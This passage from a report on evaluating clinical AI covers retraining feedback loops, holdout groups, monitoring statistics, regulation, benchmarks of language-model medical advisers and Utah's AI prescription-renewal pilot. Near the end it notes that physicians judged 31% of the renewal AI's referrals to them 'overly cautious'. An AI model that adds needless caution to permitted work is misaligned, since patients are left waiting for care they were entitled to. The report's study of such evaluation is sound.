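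Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining keeps the scores swinging between two values if, near the point where they would otherwise settle, raising the score by one point lowers the risk by a point or more. The proof assumes that patients and clinicians' habits stay the same, so there is no drift for retraining to correct. In practice, drift occurs together with the score's own effect on risk, and it is often impossible to tell from ordinary records which one has made a model less accurate. The harm from retraining is a theoretical result that the study does not measure in patients.

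### Designs that measure a tool's effect

Before launch, a hospital can run a tool in silent mode, with its output hidden from clinicians. The online handbook *Evaluation and Monitoring* calls this shadow deployment and recommends it in addition to a test on the hospital's own past records. Silent mode reveals missing data, the likely number of alerts and the model's accuracy before its alerts affect treatment, but it cannot show what happens when clinicians respond to them.

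A staggered rollout can provide a comparison group if the hospital chooses at random which wards get the tool first, as in the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts. The main disadvantage is that the comparison ends once every ward has the tool. If the tool becomes harmful two years later, perhaps because new staff respond to alerts differently, the hospital can't detect the change by comparing wards with and without it.

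A holdout group solves this problem. It consists of patients randomly chosen to be treated without the tool after it has gone into use, so the hospital can keep comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. Their records also provide clean data for retraining the tool. Chen and colleagues show how to use the other patients' records as well, by weighting each patient by the estimated chance of having the outcome without the intervention. In tests on simulated and real data, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the holdout group alone.

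Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how many patients to hold out for retraining the model. If the group is too small, the next model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, many patients go without a useful score. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that holding out about 10,300 (2.6%) would lead to the fewest cases.

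Under simpler assumptions, the best size for a holdout group grows with the square root of the population. If that applied here, a hospital with 4,000 pregnancies over five years would have to hold out about 1,000, or a quarter of them. Small hospitals would therefore do better to share a holdout group than to create their own.

These sizes are for retraining a score, not for detecting harm. A holdout group of 10,300 among 400,000 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in an outcome from about 2% to 2.4%. It could detect harm to a smaller group of patients only if the harm were much greater.

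Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without a holdout group can be unethical because it exposes everyone to inaccurate scores. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool is part of standard care, patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of resources. That objection is strong if a trial has shown that the tool helps patients like them, but much weaker if nobody knows the tool's effect, because the patients in the holdout group might be better off. The hospital can end the comparison if the tool proves clearly helpful or harmful.

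Hospitals that won't withhold a tool can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, a method called a regression discontinuity design. If the threshold is 6, patients who score 5.9 and 6.1 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 6.1 trigger an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the method to models that a hospital keeps updating. The method assumes that clinicians do not alter a patient's data to push the score over the threshold. It also reveals little about patients far above the threshold, who may respond differently.

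When a model is updated, an earlier trial may no longer apply. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses the earlier trial to find upper and lower limits for the updated model's effect. The method assumes that a patient does no worse with a correct prediction than with an incorrect one. The possible harm in ELAIA-1 followed correct alerts, so this assumption may be false.

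### How many patients a hospital needs

The number of patients needed to detect harm depends mostly on how large the harm is. Let p₀ be the death rate without the tool and p₁ the rate with it. To detect the difference with 80% power, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The table shows how many patients are needed to detect the rise in the death rate at ELAIA-1's non-teaching hospitals, from 8.6% to 15.6%, and three smaller rises. It also shows how long this would take at a hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year, half of them in a holdout group, both for all eligible patients and for a subgroup that makes up 5% of them.

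| Death rate with the tool, if it is 8.6% without | Patients in each group | Time for the whole hospital | Time for the 5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6% | 340 | 8 months | 13 years |
| 11.6% | 1,600 | 3 years | 63 years |
| 10.6% | 3,400 | 7 years | 136 years |
| 9.6% | 13,000 | 26 years | 520 years |

In the last row, the tool would have caused about 130 deaths before the hospital had enough data. If the hospital withheld the tool from only 10% of patients instead of half, it would need about 72 years instead of 26. A small hospital that sees no sign of harm has therefore learned very little, unless the harm it is looking for is large.

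Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a sample-size formula for a related test, in which researchers assign predictions at random to learn whether predictions change outcomes. For death rates of 8.6% and 9.6%, the formula gives about 6,400 patients in each group, half the figure above. But at that size a typical result just reaches significance, so the study would miss the difference about half the time. The test also involves giving some clinicians deliberately meaningless predictions, which is harder to justify than randomly hiding real ones, as a holdout group does.

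Hospitals can get an answer sooner by combining their data. Fifty hospitals of this size would have 26,000 patients in about six months. But the combined average could hide opposite effects at different hospitals, as it did in ELAIA-1. It would be better to group similar hospitals, such as small non-teaching ones, and analyse each group separately. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that organisations often keep their data in separate systems, which may limit such monitoring. Combining data matters most for rare groups of patients, because even a large hospital may see too few of them.

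### The price of many looks

A hospital that monitors a tool compares outcomes repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose it checks every three months for five years, each time testing all the data collected so far at the 5% level. Even if the tool is harmless, there is about a 25% chance that at least one of the 20 checks will show a significant difference. If the hospital does this separately in ten groups of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 94%.

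The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the 200 tests and respond only to P values below 0.00025. The groups with and without the tool would then each need about 2.6 times as many patients to keep 80% power at the last check. Detecting the rise from 8.6% to 15.6% would require about 870 patients in each group instead of 340, and detecting the rise to 9.6% would require more than 33,000 in each group.

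This correction is stricter than necessary, because successive checks use much of the same data. Many monitoring methods use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead. Suppose a hospital wants at least 20% of a tool's alerts to be correct. It adds 0.2 to a running total for every false alert and subtracts 0.8 for every correct one. If 20% are correct, the total stays level on average. If only 10% are correct, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per alert. The hospital raises an alarm when the total has risen from any earlier point by more than a set limit. It chooses the limit to keep the chance of a false alarm low over the whole monitoring period.

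*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several versions of this method by simulating a model that predicts hospital readmission. Some versions track the average accuracy of predictions, others track it within groups named in advance, and the strictest checks for any group in which the predicted risks are too extreme.

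A method that did not correct for the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect some changes and among the slowest to detect others. Of the methods that did correct for it, the strictest was consistently best at detecting a decline, although a hospital may find its alarms harder to interpret. Tracking named groups helped when the decline was confined to one of them. It is less useful if the hospital chooses the wrong groups, and the hospital still has to correct for the number of groups and checks.

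Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients on the treatment that clinicians chose less often, because randomisation gave that treatment to more people. It slowed detection when the change affected patients on the more common treatment.

All these simulations tracked accuracy. Feng and colleagues note that measuring a tool's overall effect on patients would require a different kind of randomisation. A hospital could apply a CUSUM to the difference in deaths between a holdout group and other patients, but it would still need the numbers calculated above. It makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, such as patients at each type of hospital. It also makes sense to accept more false alarms than a researcher would, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than missing a problem that may lead to deaths.

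### What hospitals do

Many hospitals do much less than this. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, reported by the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals asked about their evaluations, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to have made these checks.

The following year's survey showed some improvement. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 71% checked all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias. About 79% monitored or evaluated at least some models after introducing them. But the survey's question about monitoring was so broad that the 79% could include hospitals that only counted alerts as well as those that compared patients' outcomes. Small and rural hospitals used predictive models less often than large urban ones and were also less likely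 to evaluate them locally.

Developers had a plan for surveillance after deployment for only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring.

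*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) promotes a method that hospitals can use without access to a tool's inner workings, and tests it on software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A set of other models examines each scan, and if they disagree with the software, the software may be wrong. This can flag doubtful cases before anyone knows the right answer, but it won't catch errors that the software and all the other models share, and it doesn't measure what happens to patients.

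### What the rules require

The FDA has proposed that developers evaluate AI devices throughout their use, not only before approval. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure these devices' performance in practice. In January 2026 it revised its guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Software can fall outside that definition if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. The FDA's rules on monitoring devices don't apply to software outside the definition.

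In 2019 the FDA proposed letting developers update a model without seeking new approval each time, provided they monitored its performance. Liley and colleagues call this approach "potentially seriously flawed" because an update could build the effects of the old model into the new one.

From January 2025, US certification rules for health-record software required developers to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supplied, including how they had tested those tools for accuracy and fairness. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these requirements. Such information can help a hospital choose a tool, but it can't replace checking how the tool performs on the hospital's own patients.

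The European Union has postponed its main requirements. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the EU Council had given final approval to changes to the AI Act. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The Act's original list of such products includes medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the bodies writing the technical standards missed their deadlines.

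The original Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. It does not require a comparison group, so a developer could report good accuracy for years without learning whether patients do better or worse with its tool. Wery (2026) notes in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that the 2026 agreement also aims to remove double regulation. The final duties for medical devices may therefore differ from the original ones.

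## Tests of language-model medical advisers

A sepsis model uses a fixed list of measurements to produce one number. An AI adviser is a system, usually built on a language model, that gives open-ended medical advice or takes clinical actions. It accepts whatever a doctor or patient types and can answer with anything from a single diagnosis to a full treatment plan, so it can be wrong in many more ways than a sepsis model.

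A hospital can adjust a sepsis alert by moving its threshold, but an AI adviser has no single setting like this. It may leave out an urgent test for one patient and recommend a dangerous drug for the next, and fixing the first error may not fix the second. Developers also change these systems often, so test results go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, one company asked researchers to repeat their test because its system was being updated when they ran it.

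### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is designed to work out a diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, in which a language model plays five doctors who discuss the case. One ranks the possible diagnoses, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient. A second program holds the full case and reveals a finding only when MAI-DxO asks the right question or orders the right test.

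A later version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

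Patients could be worse off with such a system when it is wrong and their own physician would have been right. Nori and colleagues do not count these cases in their results section, and EconoTimes gives only overall accuracy for the *Science* version. The overall figures still limit how common these cases can be, just as survival rates limit the share of patients a treatment can harm. The last column below shows the expected share if the system and the physicians made mistakes independently.

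| Cases | Physicians right | System wrong | Physicians right and system wrong | If mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 36% | 17% | 0% to 17% | 6% |
| Typical emergencies | 47% | 20% | 0% to 20% | 9% |

If a hospital replaced its physicians' diagnoses with the system's, up to one in five emergency patients could get a wrong diagnosis instead of a correct one, even though many more would benefit. These limits assume that both figures cover the same cases. In the 2025 version, physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases. Instead of relying on limits, researchers can count the cases that only the physician got right, because a physician and a program can diagnose the same written case.

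Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. It would be a serious failure, for example, to send a patient with a tension headache for a brain biopsy.

The physicians worked alone, though specialists would normally help with cases this hard. No one used the system's advice to treat patients, so the study measured accuracy but not patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

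Like MAI-DxO, a language model tested in another study beat physicians at diagnosis. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) quotes Raj Manrai of Harvard Medical School, who worked on the study, as saying that the model outperformed a "very large physician baseline". The model used only text, whereas doctors also have to consider images, sounds and how a patient looks.

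### Benchmarks that measure harm

A language model that diagnoses correctly can still give unsafe advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests what models recommend doing for a patient. Its benchmark uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and the latest version covers models from 2026. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue it. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent a reaction.

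For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means taking it could. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the extreme rating. For example, if two gave a 9 and one gave an 8, omitting the action counts as a moderate error.

Across 20 language models and four medical search tools, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The medical search tools, which look up articles or guidelines before answering, had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer on average than inaction. No patient was treated on the advice, so these rates describe only possible harm, in a chosen set of cases.

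More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An omission can't leave a patient worse off than no advice and no treatment would, but it can leave them worse off than ordinary care if a doctor trusts the adviser's plan and skips a test they would otherwise have ordered. A harmful recommendation can endanger even a patient who needed no treatment. Wu and colleagues also found that omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models, so harmful recommendations may make up a larger share as models improve.

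The grading probably overstates omissions. The grading program often counted implied actions as missing, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

NOHARM's main score gives severe errors 24 times the weight of mild ones, and moderate errors 8 times. Suppose a case calls for one action of severe importance, one of moderate importance and four of mild importance, for a total weight of 24 + 8 + 4 = 36. An answer that leaves out only the most important action covers 12/36, or 33%, of the total weight. An answer that leaves out all four mild ones covers 32/36, or 89%. An unweighted count would give the first answer 5/6, or 83%, and the second 2/6, or 33%.

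Wu and colleagues also made ten versions of each case by changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on these. A model that gives good advice on nine versions of a case and bad advice on the tenth has a high average, but a patient with the tenth version's history would get the bad advice. The study therefore looked at each model's worst result across versions as well as its average. It did not report results by patient group, such as age or sex.

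Newer benchmarks also find that models err more by leaving things out than by making wrong recommendations. *IatroBench* (2026) gave six models a separate score for each kind of error, with higher scores meaning more harm. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Average harm from omissions | Average harm from recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
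| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Of these four models, GPT-5.2 ranks safest and Mistral Large least safe on dangerous recommendations alone, but Mistral Large ranks ahead of GPT-5.2 on omissions alone. An Opus model did the scoring, which may have favoured the Opus model in the test.

Using language models as judges can cause larger problems. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to score 2,849 medical answers for several kinds of harm, cites research in which different models showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). NOHARM's automatic grader, however, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. One likely reason is that it only had to decide whether an answer contained an action that physicians had already rated, which is easier than judging how harmful the answer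 was.

*No-Harm-Jury* also cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions to be unsafe.

### When doctors use the advice

Benchmarks test the adviser alone, but a doctor may correct its mistakes or ignore its good advice. Wu and colleagues studied this with 101 American physicians, who each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. The physicians did two cases with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, in random order.

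Physicians wrote better plans on average when they had access to AI. Their plans still scored below those of the best models working alone, partly because the physicians left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. The physicians also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either set alone.

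The study did not count plans that the AI made worse. Counting them would have been hard because no physician wrote a plan for the same case both with and without AI. The researchers could have compared each case's average score with and without AI, but each group had only 202 plans for 100 cases, or about two per case, which is too few to tell whether AI made physicians' plans worse for a particular kind of patient.

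A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), followed doctors and other clinicians treating real patients at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. It evaluated AI Consult, a language-model assistant that ran in the background and checked the record at set points in each visit, such as after the clinician had entered the patient's symptoms and vital signs. The first version of the tool had given feedback only when clinicians asked for it.

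The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewing records found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the errors affected real care, but an error in a record does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed.

A language-model assistant can reduce the total number of errors and still cause new ones, just as a prediction tool can reduce total deaths and still cause some. To find the new errors, reviewers would have to look for visits in which a clinician had the right diagnosis but changed it after seeing the assistant's feedback.

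Penda had audited 100 randomly chosen cases during the first version's early use. An audit of this size can find common problems but not rare ones. If the assistant caused a serious error in one visit in 200, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 100 cases contained one (0.995¹⁰⁰).

### When patients use the advice

Members of the public have less knowledge to help them catch a chatbot's mistakes, and they may not know which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other source they chose.

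Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people using other sources. The gap of about 60 points in naming conditions arose when people and models conversed. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of these conversations and found that people often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

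The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were already old when it was published. Newer models may ask better questions, but a stronger model alone may not solve the problem. In the NOHARM study, physicians using a much newer model also failed to use many of its suggestions.

Bean and colleagues had a randomised comparison group, so they could measure the effect of offering a chatbot. But their main results are averages, which could hide people whom a chatbot wrongly reassured. The participants were acting out scenarios, so anyone a chatbot misled came to no harm.

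TechBriefly's *chatgpt health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 scenarios, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers then ran each scenario in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. This design can show whether the same symptoms lead to different advice for different groups of people. But the 16 versions of each scenario are much alike, so the test provides less information than 960 separate cases would.

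ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It gave the same advice to people whose breathing was about to fail. In one of these cases, according to Digital Health Insights (2026), the tool described the danger correctly but still advised waiting. It also sent about 65% of people with non-urgent problems to a doctor.

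Missed emergencies would barely change the tool's overall accuracy. If 20 of every 1,000 users have an emergency and the tool underestimates 52% of these cases, about ten people are affected, but overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The people at greatest risk are those whose emergencies are not obvious, and a check by race or sex alone would not identify them.

Whether the tool makes these people worse off depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who follows its advice to stay at home instead of going to hospital may die as a result, but someone who follows its advice to see a doctor the next day instead of waiting a week is better off, even though the advice was wrong. The study tested the tool on invented patients without a comparison group, so this harm is possible, but the study did not measure it.

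### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

In all these studies a person decides what to do with the advice, but Utah is testing a system meant to act without a doctor's approval. In January 2026 it began letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The system can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time.

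According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the AI prescription-renewal system's decisions before they take effect for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. The system must pass complex cases to a clinician, and patients must be told they are dealing with AI.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. At these rates, every 1,000 requests would include about 65 renewals that a physician would not have approved. Some of these disagreements may be about paperwork or a missed check-up and others about a drug that is no longer safe for the patient, but the agreement rate does not distinguish them.

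The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They also saw the system's recommendation before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Physicians were still checking decisions during this period, so the results do not show what happens without those checks.

Agreement also doesn't show how patients fared. A renewal could harm someone whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, and a refusal could leave someone without blood pressure tablets for weeks. But many patients struggle to get an appointment, and without automated renewal they may get no drug. To find out whether patients are better or worse off, the state would need to compare their health with that of similar patients who renew in the usual way.

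The planned checks are also too few to find rare harms. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously harmed a patient, the chance of seeing no such case would be 78% among the first 250 patients and 29% among all 1,250. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, each drug would have six or seven patients, so a mistake that affected only people taking one particular drug could easily go unnoticed.

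Utah's medical licensing board, which had not been consulted before the launch, demanded in April 2026 that the state shut the pilot down. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the board feared automated renewals would bypass safeguards, but the state kept the pilot running. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's existing health record before renewing a drug. The memo weighs the advantages of access against how much information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. The requirement would matter most for patients whose records contain something they don't know or don't mention, such as a recent blood test showing that their usual dose is now too high.

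## Validating advisers that act with less supervision

Utah plans to reduce physicians' checks on automated prescription renewals as evidence of safety builds up. The added risk depends partly on how many of the AI's mistakes physicians would have caught, and in experiments clinicians have missed many AI mistakes.

### How well clinicians catch wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians judged some cases alone, some with an ordinary AI model and some with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*,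 one biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are from a baseline of 73.0%. The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the damage from biased models, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in older patients.

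A hospital could easily overlook such a bias. Suppose a model works normally for 90% of patients and is biased for the other 10%. Clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), even though their accuracy for the 10% would fall by about 11 points. The average would stay above its baseline until the model was biased for about a fifth of patients.

The same AI can also help one clinician and mislead another. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Without AI, their average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. With AI, the average error fell by 0.47 points in the half who gained most and rose by 0.36 points in the other half. These changes are small, but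 when the AI's estimate was wrong by more than 80 points, the radiologists' error grew by about 17 points.

Neither experience, specialising in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools nor skill without AI reliably predicted who would gain from AI help. A hospital therefore cannot make review safe just by choosing senior reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms in which experience limited the harm from wrong advice but did not prevent it. When 27 radiologists saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI, the accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%.

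Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who received advice with planted errors in three of six cases scored 14 points lower than those who received the unaltered advice. Both groups received unaltered advice in the other three cases, so the loss in the three flawed cases was probably larger.

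Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted the answers that AI made worse as well as those it improved. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, saw a language model's answers with cited sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

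Citations, which are meant to help reviewers spot a model's mistakes, may have made some mistakes more convincing in a study by Chanda and colleagues. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support. The researchers did not assign this support at random, so harder questions could explain part of the difference.

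Doctors also override good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians scored 74% without a language model and 76% with it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that once AI alone consistently outperforms physicians, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a human lowered performance on tasks where AI alone was better. They acknowledge that most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four authors have financial ties to AI companies.

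Even if removing a human reviewer would improve a tool's decisions on average, the reviewer might still protect a particular group. Suppose that in every 100 cases, the reviewer changes five of the tool's correct decisions to wrong ones and corrects two of its errors. Removing the reviewer would mean three more correct decisions per 100 cases, but if most of the corrected errors involve patients with the same rare condition, those patients would be worse off.

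Clinicians may behave differently in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers could not tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the visit. This is evidence that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot's output, but it does not show how they respond when the chatbot is wrong.

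### Errors that reviewers share

Even a reviewer who never deferred to the AI would miss the errors they would have made themselves. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that each hospital measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with a language model's before using the model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without AI, the model would diagnose the same cases, and evaluators would count how often each was wrong and how often both were wrong on the same case.

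In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the model is wrong in 75 and the clinician in 95. Both are wrong in 15 cases, compared with about seven if their errors were unrelated. The clinician's review could therefore catch at most 60 of the model's 75 errors.

Review is even harder when an AI system takes a series of steps. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined what happened after such a system made an error. Rejecting the faulty step resolved the error by the next checkpoint in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the source of the data. With no intervention, 24% of errors resolved. A structured correction resolved 67% to 79%, but a new potentially harmful problem followed in about three in ten cases, more often than after a rejection alone.

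### What is lost without a reviewer

A reviewer still has some value. In Utah's pilot, a second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had declined to approve, and usually judged them acceptable. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. The rest, which neither physician approved, amount to about 22 in every 1,000 requests. Slides from the State of Utah describe the risk in cases of disagreement as generally mild, but the state removed one drug from the pilot.

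A doctor may notice things unrelated to the request. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. Doctors also make different mistakes, whereas an automated system may repeat the same mistake for every similar patient in the state. Once nobody reviews the system's decisions, the hospital loses its record of disagreements with the system, which are often the earliest sign of a problem.

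*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that patients and clinicians should always be able to have a person review an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Utah lets patients and pharmacists request such a review. This option is a useful safeguard only for people who suspect something is wrong.

### What the earlier cases imply for testing

In ELAIA-1, nearly all the kidney alerts were correct, yet at two hospitals more patients died with the alerts than without them. Accuracy or agreement with physicians is therefore not enough to show that an AI adviser is safe. Evaluators need to compare the outcomes of patients treated using the adviser with outcomes under the care they would otherwise get, which in Utah may be a late prescription renewal or no drug at all. The chatbot trial shows that researchers can randomise the use of a language model in ordinary care.

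An overall comparison could still hide harm to some groups, so before evaluators see any results, they should name the patient groups and sites they will analyse. The warfarin trial's finding about Black patients was convincing largely because its investigators had done this. For AI advisers, the list should go beyond age, sex and race to groups such as patients taking each drug the system can renew and people whose emergencies are not obvious. Evaluators should define these groups using information recorded before the advice is given, because advice can change a patient's diagnosis. Even with a careful list, the analysis can miss harm to a group that nobody thought to include.

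Each group and site also needs its own stopping rule. ELAIA-1's safety board never looked at the hospitals separately, and even if it had, its strict guideline would probably not have stopped the alerts halfway through the trial. A looser rule with a milder consequence would work better. For example, if the P value for harm in one group fell below 0.05, that group could return to full physician review while the others continued. If the adviser were harmless and each of ten independent groups were checked once, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. A cutoff of 0.01 would reduce that to 10% but miss more real harm.

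Pausing a tool because of possible harm should lead to a closer test of that harm. After ELAIA-1, an ethics board kept the next trial out of the two non-teaching hospitals, and nobody learned whether the danger there was real.

Evaluators should treat a major update as a new intervention. In Utah, reviewing physicians thought 31% of the AI's referrals to them were "overly cautious," and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Patients the AI used to refer to a doctor would then get automatic renewals, and the earlier agreement rate on renewals would not cover them. Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after any material version change, and warn that a model can improve on average while its errors shift to the cases where clinicians also go wrong.

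It is not obvious which updates count as major. One reasonable test is to run the old and new versions on the same large set of past cases and count how many decisions change in each named group. This can show that the tool's behaviour has changed, but not how the change affects patients.

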